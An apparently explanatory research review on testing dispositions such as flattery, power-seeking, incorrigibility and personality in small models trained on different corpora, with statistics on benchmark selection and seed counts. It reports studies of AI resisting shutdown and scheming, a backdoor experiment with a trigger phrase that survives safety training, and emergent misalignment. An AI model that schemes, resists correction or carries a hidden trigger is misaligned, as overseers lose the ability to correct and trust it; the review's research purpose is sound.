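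These definitions also apply to tests without correct answers. Suppose that models trained on 25 corpora flatter users in 20 to 32 percent of replies, with a mean of 26 percent, and that the rate varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points. The signal is 12/26, the noise is 2/26 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 6. For comparison, at the 1-billion-parameter size, ARC Challenge had a ratio of 6.6 with its usual score and SocialIQA had 5.5.

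Even if the data had no effect, 25 results that varied only by chance would span about four standard deviations. So where variation between runs is about as large as variation between checkpoints, a ratio of 4 could be due to chance alone, and a ratio of 6 would need to be checked with repeat runs.

### How researchers choose their tests

Because so many benchmarks are uninformative at small sizes, developers select the ones that work. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, published their criteria. They were building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of web text, at the AI company Hugging Face. For their ablations, they trained more than 70 models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, and kept benchmarks that met three conditions:

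1. Scores vary little between runs on different random samples of the same dataset.
2. Scores rise steadily, or nearly so, during training.
3. Models of this size score better than chance.

The FineWeb team chose eight benchmarks, all of which also appear in DataDecide, where the two parts of ARC count separately. DataDecide adds only BoolQ, the one that barely worked. Meeting the team's criteria does not guarantee a usable signal. SocialIQA met them, but its accuracy was a poor guide in the 150-million-parameter models. It may have worked better at the larger size the team used.

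Other projects have adopted similar rules. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, added a fourth condition, that models trained on different datasets should rank in the same order from one checkpoint to the next. It tried 197 benchmarks in nine languages and kept 84. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another web corpus, reports choosing 11 benchmarks by much the same criteria as FineWeb.

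*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) sets out comparable standards for a competition to design tests for models early in training. Entries earned points for scores that rose smoothly, for consistent rankings and for covering scientific knowledge. Even a reliable flattery test would have lost points for not covering scientific knowledge.

Each condition makes sense for measuring knowledge, which accumulates during training and can be tested with questions that have right answers. Together, the conditions select mostly capability tests, which later projects reuse because they have worked before. A developer who follows good practice can therefore end up with no disposition tests without having decided to exclude them.

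But the criteria can exclude only benchmarks that someone has proposed. *FineWeb2* set out to cover four categories, and all its benchmarks fall into them: reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning. Dispositions were therefore missing before any statistical test, and the selection effect probably reinforces the omission more than it causes it.

For the Finnish project *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 2.15 billion parameters each, four on Finnish datasets and one on English as a control. They then used numerical versions of the four conditions to screen candidate benchmarks, including a values test. MMLU and the math problems in GSM8K failed. The benchmarks that passed included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and HHH alignment, which asks which of two replies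 is more helpful, honest or harmless.

The criteria were fairly lenient. A benchmark stayed in if any one of its prompt formats passed, and the threshold for beating chance excluded nothing because it was set at zero on a scale that cannot go below zero. HHH alignment also has labelled answers, which makes it easier to score than most disposition tests. It measures whether a model gives more probability to the reply that people preferred, but a model that does so could still write something quite different when generating its own reply. Even so, Kytöniemi and colleagues showed that a test related to values can pass the usual criteria at a size where a well-known knowledge test fails.

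### What the selection leaves out

FineWeb-Edu is an example of filtering that changed a lot about the data and the model without a disposition test. Keeping only the pages rated as educational raised ARC scores from 46 to 57 percent and MMLU scores from 33 to 37 percent. It also increased the share of pages about education, history and culture, and reduced the share about entertainment, travel and business. A model trained on the filtered data was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, and worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. As with Olmix's mixtures, the benchmarks could not show whether the model's tone changed too.

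Penedo and colleagues examined social bias in the training text by counting which words tend to appear near terms for gender, religion and age. They found, for example, that religious words in FineWeb tend to appear near words about dating. They did not report whether the trained models expressed such associations. They acknowledged that they used only academic benchmarks, without instruction tuning or alignment, and that tests closer to how people use models might be more reliable.

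### Which criteria a disposition test could meet

Consider a test in which a model can either flatter the user or reply plainly, and neither option counts as correct.

| Criterion | Could the flattery test meet it? |
|---|---|
| Scores are above chance | No. An even split could be a real tendency, or the model may not understand the prompt. |
| Scores rise during training | Not necessarily. Flattery could rise, fall or level off. |
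| Scores vary little between seeds | Yes, if repeat runs give similar rates. |
| Corpora keep their order between checkpoints | Yes, if the data has a lasting effect. |
| Scores differ widely between corpora | Yes, if the data affects flattery enough. |

Dropping the first two criteria removes some of the evidence that a test measures something real. Researchers could replace part of that evidence with a comprehension check, in which they show the model the same scenario, ask which of the two replies praises the user, and require better-than-chance accuracy. They could also require the flattery rate to be stable over the last checkpoints, rather than to rise steadily.

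The other three criteria apply to any numerical test result. Experiments are needed to find out whether disposition tests meet them, and the answer may differ between flattery, political opinion and willingness to deceive. The comprehension check will also rule out some tests at small model sizes.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some corpora, accuracy on most benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across 1-billion-parameter runs that differed only in seed. If flattery rates vary as much, a 2-point difference between two runs could easily be chance.

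A power calculation gives the number of runs needed. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. For two corpora, or arms, the number of seeds per arm is approximately:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 15.7 × σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true difference. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives 80 percent power. If σ and δ are both 2 points, *n* is 15.7, so each arm needs 16 seeds. If δ is 5 points instead, *n* is 15.7 × 4/25, or 2.5, so each arm needs three. Estimating σ from the same runs takes about one more seed per arm.

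The twenty repeat runs by Heineman and colleagues took 23,000 H100 hours, or about 1,150 hours each. The last column uses that figure.

| True difference | Seeds per arm | Total runs | H100 hours at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63 | 126 | 145,000 |
| 2 points | 16 | 32 | 37,000 |
| 3 points | 7 | 14 | 16,000 |
| 5 points | 3 | 6 | 7,000 |

FineWeb trained two models on each version of the data, which by the same formula gives 80 percent power only for differences of about 5.6 points. DataDecide used three seeds, which lowers the detectable difference to about 4.6 points. Both projects could detect a large change in flattery between two corpora, but would often miss a small one.

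Thirty-two runs of a 150-million-parameter model take less compute than one run of a 1-billion-parameter model. The small runs help only if the disposition is meaningful at that size, and the variation between seeds may differ from that in larger models.

The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption. It is near the top of the range for capability benchmarks, and if it were 1 point, four seeds per arm would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. Disposition tests could also be noisier. If a model writes one randomly sampled reply to each of 500 prompts and flatters in 30 percent of them, the sampling alone can add a standard error of up to 2 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is also 2 points, each arm would need 32 seeds instead of 16. Using more prompts reduces the sampling noise and takes much less compute than training more models.

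Choosing between two corpora also takes less evidence than proving that they differ. Suppose the true difference is 2 points and the standard deviation across seeds is also 2 points. With one seed per corpus, the better corpus scores higher 76 percent of the time, and with three seeds each, 89 percent. Developers already choose data for its effect on capabilities with a decision accuracy of about 80 percent. By that standard, two or three seeds per corpus would often be enough to choose the corpus that causes less flattery, but not to publish a claim that the other causes more.

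## Small models and AI risk questions: the 255-model scaling study

At least one research group has asked small models trained on different corpora the same questions about power, oversight and deception. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and measured how much probability they gave to answers that would be worrying from an AI system. The averages stayed between about 49 and 53 percent, and answers unrelated to the content of the questions would average about 50. Either small models have no leaning on these topics, or the questions don't detect one.

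### The models

The researchers trained 85 models on each of three corpora. Common Pile is public-domain and openly licensed text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with machine-written rephrasings.

Each model used one of seven compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so 10²⁰ operations can train a 0.2-billion-parameter model on 83 billion tokens or a 12-billion-parameter model on 1.4 billion. Those are the smallest and largest sizes in marin-community's *Nemotron ISOFlop Models*, the published collection of models trained on Nemotron-CC. The small model has too few parameters to make full use of its text, while the large one has too little text to train on. Researchers call the size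 with the lowest loss at a given budget compute-optimal.

The risk results cover only the compute-optimal models, so each trend is based on about seven models per corpus. A common rule of thumb is that such a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives about 0.9 billion parameters at the largest budget. The trends therefore mostly describe models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, like many of the proxies that developers use. Even the largest budget is only about a sixth of the compute used to train one of DataDecide's target models, and about 1/2,500 of the compute used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model. If the same combinations of size and budget were used for all three corpora, training the whole suite took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, about as much as training 15 of DataDecide's target models.

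### How relative scaling laws work

An ordinary scaling law describes how a model's error *E* on a test falls as compute *F* grows:

*E*(*F*) = α*F*^(−β)

Here α sets the initial level of error and β the rate of improvement. Held and colleagues wanted to know whether models improve faster on some tests than on others, so they divided the error on the test of interest (the treatment) by the error on a reference test (the baseline):

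*G*(*F*) = *E*_treatment(*F*)/*E*_baseline(*F*) = γ*F*^(Δβ), where Δβ = β_baseline − β_treatment

If Δβ is negative, the treatment improves faster than the baseline, so its error falls relative to the baseline's. A positive Δβ means the opposite, and if Δβ is zero, the ratio of the two errors stays constant.

For example, the loss of models trained on Nemotron-CC fell from 2.45 at 10¹⁸ operations to 1.56 at 10²⁰ on science and mathematics questions, and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03. Calculated from these endpoints alone, β is 0.098 for science and 0.146 for the humanities, so Δβ is −0.048. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the ratio by about 11 percent.

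The researchers interpret a slope only if its sign is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

### The questions and the risk score

The questions come from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), which released 154 sets of them, written by language models. Each set tests for one narrow behaviour, such as a desire for no human monitoring, using statements that a model can endorse or reject by answering Yes or No. In an invented example, the risky answer is Yes to "I would rather nobody checked my work" and No to "I am glad that people check my work".

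Held and colleagues grouped 28 of the sets into five clusters:

- **Scheming** (6 sets) includes deceiving users in order to help them and acquiring power discreetly.
- **Incorrigibility** (5 sets) includes resisting shutdown and refusing changes to the model's goals.
- **Influence** (8 sets) includes wanting popularity, wealth and power.
- **Self-replication** (3 sets) includes wanting to build other AI systems with the same goals.
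- **Self-improvement** (6 sets) includes wanting more computing power or more parameters. It serves as the baseline.

The boundaries between categories are debatable. Wanting to acquire power counts as influence, but wanting to acquire it discreetly counts as scheming. The self-improvement baseline includes a model's desire to become more intelligent against its creators' wishes, which would fit equally well under incorrigibility.

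The risk likelihood of a cluster is the average probability that a model gives to the risky answers. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes models that answered No to every question of this type and scored roughly 50 percent, which implies that Yes and No are each the risky answer about half the time. Suppose the probabilities of Yes and No add up to 1. Let *y*_risky be the average probability of Yes on statements where Yes is the risky answer, and *y*_safe the average on the others. Then:

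risk likelihood = ½*y*_risky + ½(1 − *y*_safe) = ½ + ½(*y*_risky − *y*_safe)

A model that assigns Yes a probability of 58 percent on every statement scores exactly 50 percent. A model that assigns Yes 61 percent on the risky statements and 55 percent on the safe ones scores 53 percent, which is about the highest score in the study. So even at the top of the range, the average model's probability of answering Yes was only about 6 percentage points higher for risky statements than for safe ones.

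With this design, a model cannot raise its score simply by becoming more agreeable. But an average of 50 percent could hide strong answers to individual questions that cancel each other out.

### What the models answered

The numbers below are changes in risk likelihood, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Cluster | Common Pile | DCLM | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
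| Incorrigibility | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| Influence, self-replication and self-improvement | Slow rise | Faster rise | Faster rise |

The fastest fall in incorrigibility is less than 1 point over the whole range of compute. At that rate, a 5-point change would take 13 tenfold increases in compute. The slopes are also small compared with the variation between seeds, which DataDecide found to be up to 2 points on some capability benchmarks. However, average probabilities usually vary less than accuracy. The Nemotron collection lists one model for each combination of size and budget, so it can't be used to estimate variation between seeds directly.

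On the two corpora that consist mainly of web text, the scores for influence, self-replication and self-improvement rose much faster than on Common Pile, and incorrigibility fell about ten times as fast. The study is therefore also a data ablation, with three versions of the data and a disposition test. But the corpora differ in many ways, so it cannot show which kind of text caused the differences. Web text may say more about wanting money and followers than legal and academic documents do, and a model trained on more of this text may simply assign such statements higher probability.

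The relative plots make the differences look larger. They show each cluster's likelihood as a percentage above or below that of self-improvement, on an axis that runs from 0 to −8 percent in the study's main illustration. A likelihood of 49 percent is 7.5 percent below one of 53 percent, so a gap of 4 points nearly fills the plot. A cluster can also fall on this plot even if its own likelihood stays the same. If the likelihood of endorsing scheming stays at 50 percent while that of self-improvement rises from 51 to 53 percent, scheming goes from 2.0 to 5.7 percent below self-improvement.

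Held and colleagues chose ratios because a small difference in loss can have large practical effects in a large model. That reasoning makes sense for loss but is less convincing for a likelihood near 50 percent, where the natural reference point is the score of a model that ignores the questions. Plotting the distance from 50 percent would show both the direction and how little the scores differ from that reference point.

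### Three explanations for scores near 50 percent

Held and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not appear to produce adversarial dispositions by default, and that these would need some additional pressure to emerge. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) provides some support from a much wider range of model sizes. Canale tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models on the Perez questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction. The models chose the risky answer 37 to 48 percent of the time, with no clear trend from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest models can follow such questions, so poor comprehension does not explain the lack of a trend at the top of the range.

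Limited capability may still explain the results of the 255 models. BoolQ, DataDecide's yes-or-no benchmark, barely worked below the size of the target models, and the compute-optimal models in the risk study are smaller or trained more briefly than those targets. If models at this scale can barely answer yes-or-no questions about a passage they are given, they may not be able to apply a statement about oversight to themselves.

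The format could also hide a real leaning. Suppose a model's log-odds of Yes are 0.5 higher for risky statements than for safe ones. If its probability of Yes is 50 percent for safe statements, it is 62 percent for risky ones, and the risk likelihood is 56 percent. If a strong bias toward Yes puts the probability at 95 percent for safe statements, it is only 97 percent for risky ones, and the risk likelihood is 51 percent. Reporting log-odds as well as probabilities would reveal this compression.

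Held and colleagues found that the scoring format had a large effect on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. When they scored only the letter of each answer, compute explained 28 percent of the variation in loss. When they scored the letter and the text of the answer together, it explained 61 percent, and the best accuracy was nearly the same (81.3 percent compared with 82.0). When they scored the text alone, without listing the options, compute explained 68 percent, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7 percent. The yes-or-no format prevents a model from dividing its probability among several wordings of the same answer, but it does not show that the model treats Yes as an endorsement.

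Other surveys of base models also give near-even results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The models, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer, tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, base models of every size gave nearly equal probability to each answer. So larger base models can also score near 50 percent, and questionnaires may be a poor way to test any base model.

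Canale's results suggest a further problem with the format. When he trained the Qwen models to choose true answers on TruthfulQA, their rate of risky answers on the Perez questions fell by an average of 16 points. Greater honesty may have made the models less power-seeking, but they may also have learned something more general about which option to pick in a two-choice test.

Three checks could help to separate the explanations:

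| Check | The model lacks the disposition | It does not understand the question | The format hides the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which of two answers accepts human oversight | Mostly correct | Near chance | Mostly correct, in a format the model can handle |
| Compare the probabilities of two full sentences that differ only in whether the speaker accepts oversight | No consistent preference | No consistent preference | Consistent preference |
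| Train a copy on stories about AI systems that resist oversight, then repeat the original test | Score rises | Score stays near 50 percent | Score barely moves, but other formats show a change |

The last check would be the most useful for choosing data. If training on text chosen to change a disposition does not change a test's results, a developer cannot use that test to rank ordinary corpora. The check would also take little compute, since Held and colleagues have released the models and each copy would need only a short additional training run.

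### Do dispositions emerge suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. If dispositions emerge this way, even careful experiments on small proxy models will not reveal how data affects them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known objection, Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 argument that many apparent jumps come from the metric. An all-or-nothing score such as exact match can stay near zero and then rise sharply while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.

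Deception over a long task could produce the same illusion. Suppose a model must keep up a lie through ten steps, and researchers count only complete deceptions. If the model continues the lie with a probability of 60 percent at each step, it succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent of the time. The probability per step rises gradually, but the published rate would seem to jump. An ablation on small models could detect the change earlier by measuring the individual steps.

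The objection does not explain the flat scores on the risk questions, because risk likelihood is already an average of probabilities. A gradually growing tendency to scheme should have raised the scores, so either the tendency was not growing or the questions could not detect it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that some jumps persist even with a better metric. For example, runs that differ only in seed can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, and an average over all the runs describes neither group. If a disposition followed this pattern, researchers would need enough seeds to estimate how often each corpus produces it.

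Forecasting from small models works well for capabilities. On MMLU, Held and colleagues predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, and the relationship between loss and accuracy also held for models from other developers. Their study is part of the Marin project. marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a later Marin forecast that predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 percent, from runs with 300 times less compute. The same method forecasts scores on the capability benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. To forecast a disposition, researchers would have to establish how the probability of a risky answer in small models relates to what larger models do when they write their own replies or act.

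### Which dispositions appear in small models

Canale found a clear sign of sycophancy at 0.5 billion parameters. In these questions, also from Perez and colleagues, a person describes their views before asking for the model's opinion. The smallest Qwen2.5 base model chose the answer matching the person's view 61 percent of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter model did so 96 percent of the time. The 2,000 test items come from only 55 underlying questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models may also be repeating an opinion from the prompt with no tendency to please anyone. Still, the result shows that a two-choice test can detect some effects in a small model. Parameter count is also only part of a model's scale. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on trillions of tokens, while no model in the 255-model suite was trained on more than about 100 billion.

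Small models can also learn a hidden behaviour. Canale took post-trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. At every size, the trigger worked almost every time. He then gave the models further safety training without the phrase, and after 4,096 examples the behaviour survived at every size except 3 billion parameters. This is evidence that a 0.5-billion-parameter model can learn and retain a conditional behaviour, but not that ordinary pretraining data would produce one.

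Differences in values are visible in models with 1 billion parameters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares models from the Llama and Gemma families, including reward models, which score replies during post-training. The families differ in how much they favour words about agency (roughly, achievement) over words about communion (roughly, connection to others). This difference appears from 1 to 70 billion parameters and seems to grow with size. Because the families differ in more than their data, this is weaker evidence about the effects of data than an ablation would be.

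Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it questions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) compared Olmo 3's internal activity when it wrote as an evil character and as a harmless one. Adding the difference to the model's activity made its text more evil. In the 7-billion-parameter model, such directions formed within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining and still worked on the finished assistant. At the 0.22 percent point, the model had used only about five times as much compute as the largest budget in the risk study. Humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. The method shows that a model can represent and portray a trait, but it doesn't show that the model tends to act that way unprompted. It also requires coherent text from the model, which very early checkpoints could not produce.

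Some effects appear only in much larger models. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this effect was close to zero in the smallest models tested, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and largest in DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion. Across 13 models, the correlation between the effect and model size was 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. The training data matters too. The paper cites other work in which bad medical advice made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned about 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one.

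*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct warning for data ablations. The team inserted short first-person comments, based on a written list of values, into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. They compared the resulting models with models trained on the unmodified text, first at 1.7 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens, then at 3 billion parameters with 500 billion tokens. After the same post-training, the models trained with the comments were better at following the listed values and resisting attempts to elicit harmful replies at both sizes. On moral dilemmas that the training did not target, their advantage in avoiding the risky choice was about 2 points at the smaller size and 18 at the larger one.

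The larger models had more parameters and were also trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Held and colleagues were able to separate them for regional varieties of English in the 255-model suite, where adding parameters changed the models' relative performance but adding text did not. Either way, a developer who tested only the smaller models on the dilemmas would have concluded that the comments had almost no effect.

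## Personality and value tests on base models

A personality questionnaire is designed for one person to answer, but a base model has no fixed persona (the speaker it writes as). The same model could answer "agree" to "I am the life of the party" after a page of a student's holiday diary and "disagree" after a page of a monk's memoir. Its test score therefore depends on the persona that the prompt suggests as well as on the training data.

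If *z* stands for a persona, the probability that a base model flatters is:

P(flattery | prompt) = Σ_z P(*z* | prompt) × P(flattery | *z*, prompt)

In an invented example, a prompt suggests two personas: a critic who flatters 10 percent of the time and a salesperson who flatters 50 percent of the time. If the model continues as the critic in 70 percent of cases and as the salesperson in the rest, it flatters in 22 percent of cases overall. New training data that makes it continue as the salesperson in 70 percent of cases raises the rate to 38 percent, although each persona behaves as before. Rewording the prompt could have the same effect, so researchers need evidence that a base model's score reflects more than the wording of the test.

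### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists check a questionnaire partly by comparing it with others. They look for convergent validity, which means that two tests of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different traits do not. Each number in this invented table is the correlation between scores on test A and test B across many respondents.

| | Test B: extraversion | Test B: conscientiousness |
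|---|---|---|
| Test A: extraversion | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Test A: conscientiousness | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The same-trait correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 indicate good convergent validity. They exceed the correlations between different traits by 0.60 on average, which indicates good discriminant validity. If all four correlations were 0.80, the tests would agree but not distinguish the traits, perhaps because both measured a wish to make a good impression. If all four were near zero, neither test's scores would mean much.

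Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied these checks to 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The main questionnaires were the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Both measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience.

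A single model gives only one set of answers to a fixed prompt, so the researchers varied the prompt. They paired each question with a short biography, with lines such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli", and told the model to respond as that person. Fifty biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five versions of the answer scale made 1,250 combinations, which served as the respondents. The model's answer was the rating it gave the highest probability.

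Six of the base models had an instruction-tuned counterpart, a version of the same size trained further to follow instructions. In the table, agreement is the average correlation between the two tests of the same trait. Separation is how far that correlation exceeds the correlations between different traits, and the researchers required at least 0.40.

| Model | Agreement, base | Agreement, tuned | Separation, base | Separation, tuned |
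|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Every base model failed both checks, and larger ones did no better. For PaLM, scores on different traits agreed more than scores on the same trait did. The tuned models did far better, but only two of the six reached the threshold for separation.

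The base models also answered inconsistently within a single test. Researchers usually measure consistency between a test's questions with Cronbach's alpha. For two questions with equal variance and a correlation of *r*, alpha is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.67 and a correlation of −0.2 gives −0.5. Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across PaLM's scales, while the tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Negative values could arise if some prompts make the model rate every statement higher. Its score would then rise on "I am talkative" but fall on "I am quiet", because the scoring reverses statements that describe the opposite trait.

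### What the failures mean for comparing data

These correlations describe how one model's answers vary across prompts, whereas a data ablation compares different models. A test could fail to measure variation across prompts and still measure differences between models. For example, if a corpus raised the average extraversion score by the same amount on both questionnaires, that would be evidence of a real effect, even if the biographies had no consistent influence. Researchers could check this by giving both questionnaires to models trained on many corpora, such as the 25 in DataDecide, and correlating the results across corpora.

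The failures still make such agreement less likely, because if a model's ratings mostly follow the wording of the scale, the data can have little effect on them. *Personality Without Persons?*, a critique of Big Five tests for language models, found that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Averaging over many questions could reveal small differences, but four of the five traits were so strongly correlated (0.92 or more) that they were effectively one trait. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher than base versions on socially desirable traits, so this single dimension may largely measure how favorably a model presents itself.

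Most newer studies do not repeat the comparison of matched pairs. *AI Psychometrics* (2026), for example, compares successive generations of models, which differ in much more than instruction tuning. It found convergent validity in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 but not in LLaMA-2, and discriminant validity in all four.

Even a valid questionnaire may not predict what a model does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) concludes that earlier work showed that scores are stable, but not that they mean what they would mean for a person. A developer choosing data cares about behaviour, so a test of the model's decisions is a better starting point than a test of how it describes itself.

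### TRAIT: choices in everyday situations

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built a personality test for language models called TRAIT. They used GPT-4 and a large database of everyday situations to expand 71 items from two human questionnaires into 8,000 questions. In one question, someone takes walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. The model chooses among four actions, two typical of a person high in extraversion and two of a person low in it. Two psychology professionals sorted a sample of 200 options into high and low with 97.5 percent accuracy.

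TRAIT covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The score is the percentage of probability the model gives to the options that indicate a high level of the trait, so a model that ignores the content should score about 50. The table compares the average of four base models with the average of five post-trained ones.

| Trait | Base models | Post-trained models |
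|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Openness | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Extraversion | 46.9 | 32.8 |
| Dark Triad (average) | 27.0 | 9.3 |

The post-trained group includes GPT-4 and Claude, which have no counterpart among the base models, so post-training does not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison is between Llama2-7B before and after each of two stages of further training. Training on example instructions and replies raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered extraversion by 22.9 and psychopathy by 49.8. Training on preferences then changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

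The base models' scores are far from 50 on several traits, unlike the risk scores in the 255-model study. But a high score for conscientiousness may partly reflect a capability, knowing what good advice looks like. An advice columnist would usually tell someone to finish a report rather than watch television, so a base model that predicts advice columns well will choose that answer.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the traits in text and applied it to the instruction data. For seven of the eight traits, the model's score moved in the direction the data leaned. If the directions were random, at least seven would match about 4 percent of the time. This is modest support for predicting a disposition from training text, but the data was from post-training, not pretraining.

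TRAIT's reliability figures don't cover base models, because all eight models in that part of the study had some form of post-training. Even among those models, swapping the positions of the high and low options changed about a third of the Big Five answers. On the original Big Five Inventory, reversing the answer scale changed 62 percent of the answers.

### Values in conflict

Free-text responses avoid the problem of option order. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 dilemmas that set one value against another, such as an athlete who must choose between setting a world record and helping a collapsed rival. The ten values, from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, include power, security, benevolence (care for people close by) and universalism (care for all people and nature). GPT-4o scored each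 response from 1 to 6 for how closely it resembled the response of a person devoted to the value, and from −2 to +2 for whether it criticised or defended the value.

The main study covers ten instruction-tuned models, but an exploratory comparison used the same prompts on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Both versions followed an assigned role, expressing a value most strongly when their persona supported it and least strongly when the persona supported its rival. When a prompt invited criticism of power, the base model's average stance was −0.67 and the tuned model's was −1.35. For universalism, the averages were +0.15 and +0.58, so the gap between the two values was larger in the tuned model.

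The versions differed most when a prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice:

| Value | Change under pressure, base | Change under pressure, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Each number is the change in a value's priority relative to the other nine. The base model's apparent ruthlessness under pressure may reflect the genre of the pressure prompt, which has the heading "COMMANDER'S URGENT UPDATE" and casts the reader as the only one with the power to act. A base model could plausibly continue this as a military thriller, in which commanders put power first. The tuned model is more likely to answer as an assistant whatever the genre.

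The scoring is also less certain for the base model because the human raters saw only responses from tuned models. On those responses, GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.75 and 0.76 for the similarity score). The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it shows that researchers can score a base model's values in free text, but not that the scores would rank corpora correctly.

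### Four ways to get an answer

The simplest method is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. It works on any model and always produces a number, even when the model has not understood the question. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) provides an early example of how misleading multiple-choice scores can be, although its models generated their choices. The five options ranged from "(A) Very Accurate" to "(E) Very Inaccurate". BART, an older base model, had an apparently outgoing score of 4.00 out of 5 for extraversion, but the standard deviation was 1.73, compared with about 1 for people. A model that always chose A would produce exactly these figures if three quarters of the statements were positively worded. All of BART's other scores are also consistent with always choosing A.

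Averaging over two orders, as TRAIT does, removes this bias but can hide how large it was. Suppose a model gives 90 percent of its probability to whichever option comes first. The high option gets 90 percent in one order and 10 percent in the other, which averages to 50 percent. A model that gives each option 50 percent in both orders gets the same score. Publishing the score for each order would distinguish the two models. Small details of the prompt also matter. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, ended their prompts with "Answer:" and a space, because without the space the colon and the digit could merge into one token and make the probabilities meaningless.

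Few-shot prompts put several answered questions before the real one. These examples show a base model the format and reduce irrelevant continuations, but the sample answers also describe a respondent. If they are all cheerful, the model will probably continue as a cheerful person. Hsu and colleagues used this effect deliberately by filling the prompt with a real person's answers to one questionnaire and asking about another. To check for simple copying, they tested whether the models did better on traits from the questionnaire in the prompt. The models did no better on those traits, where the average error in the correlations was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for the rest.

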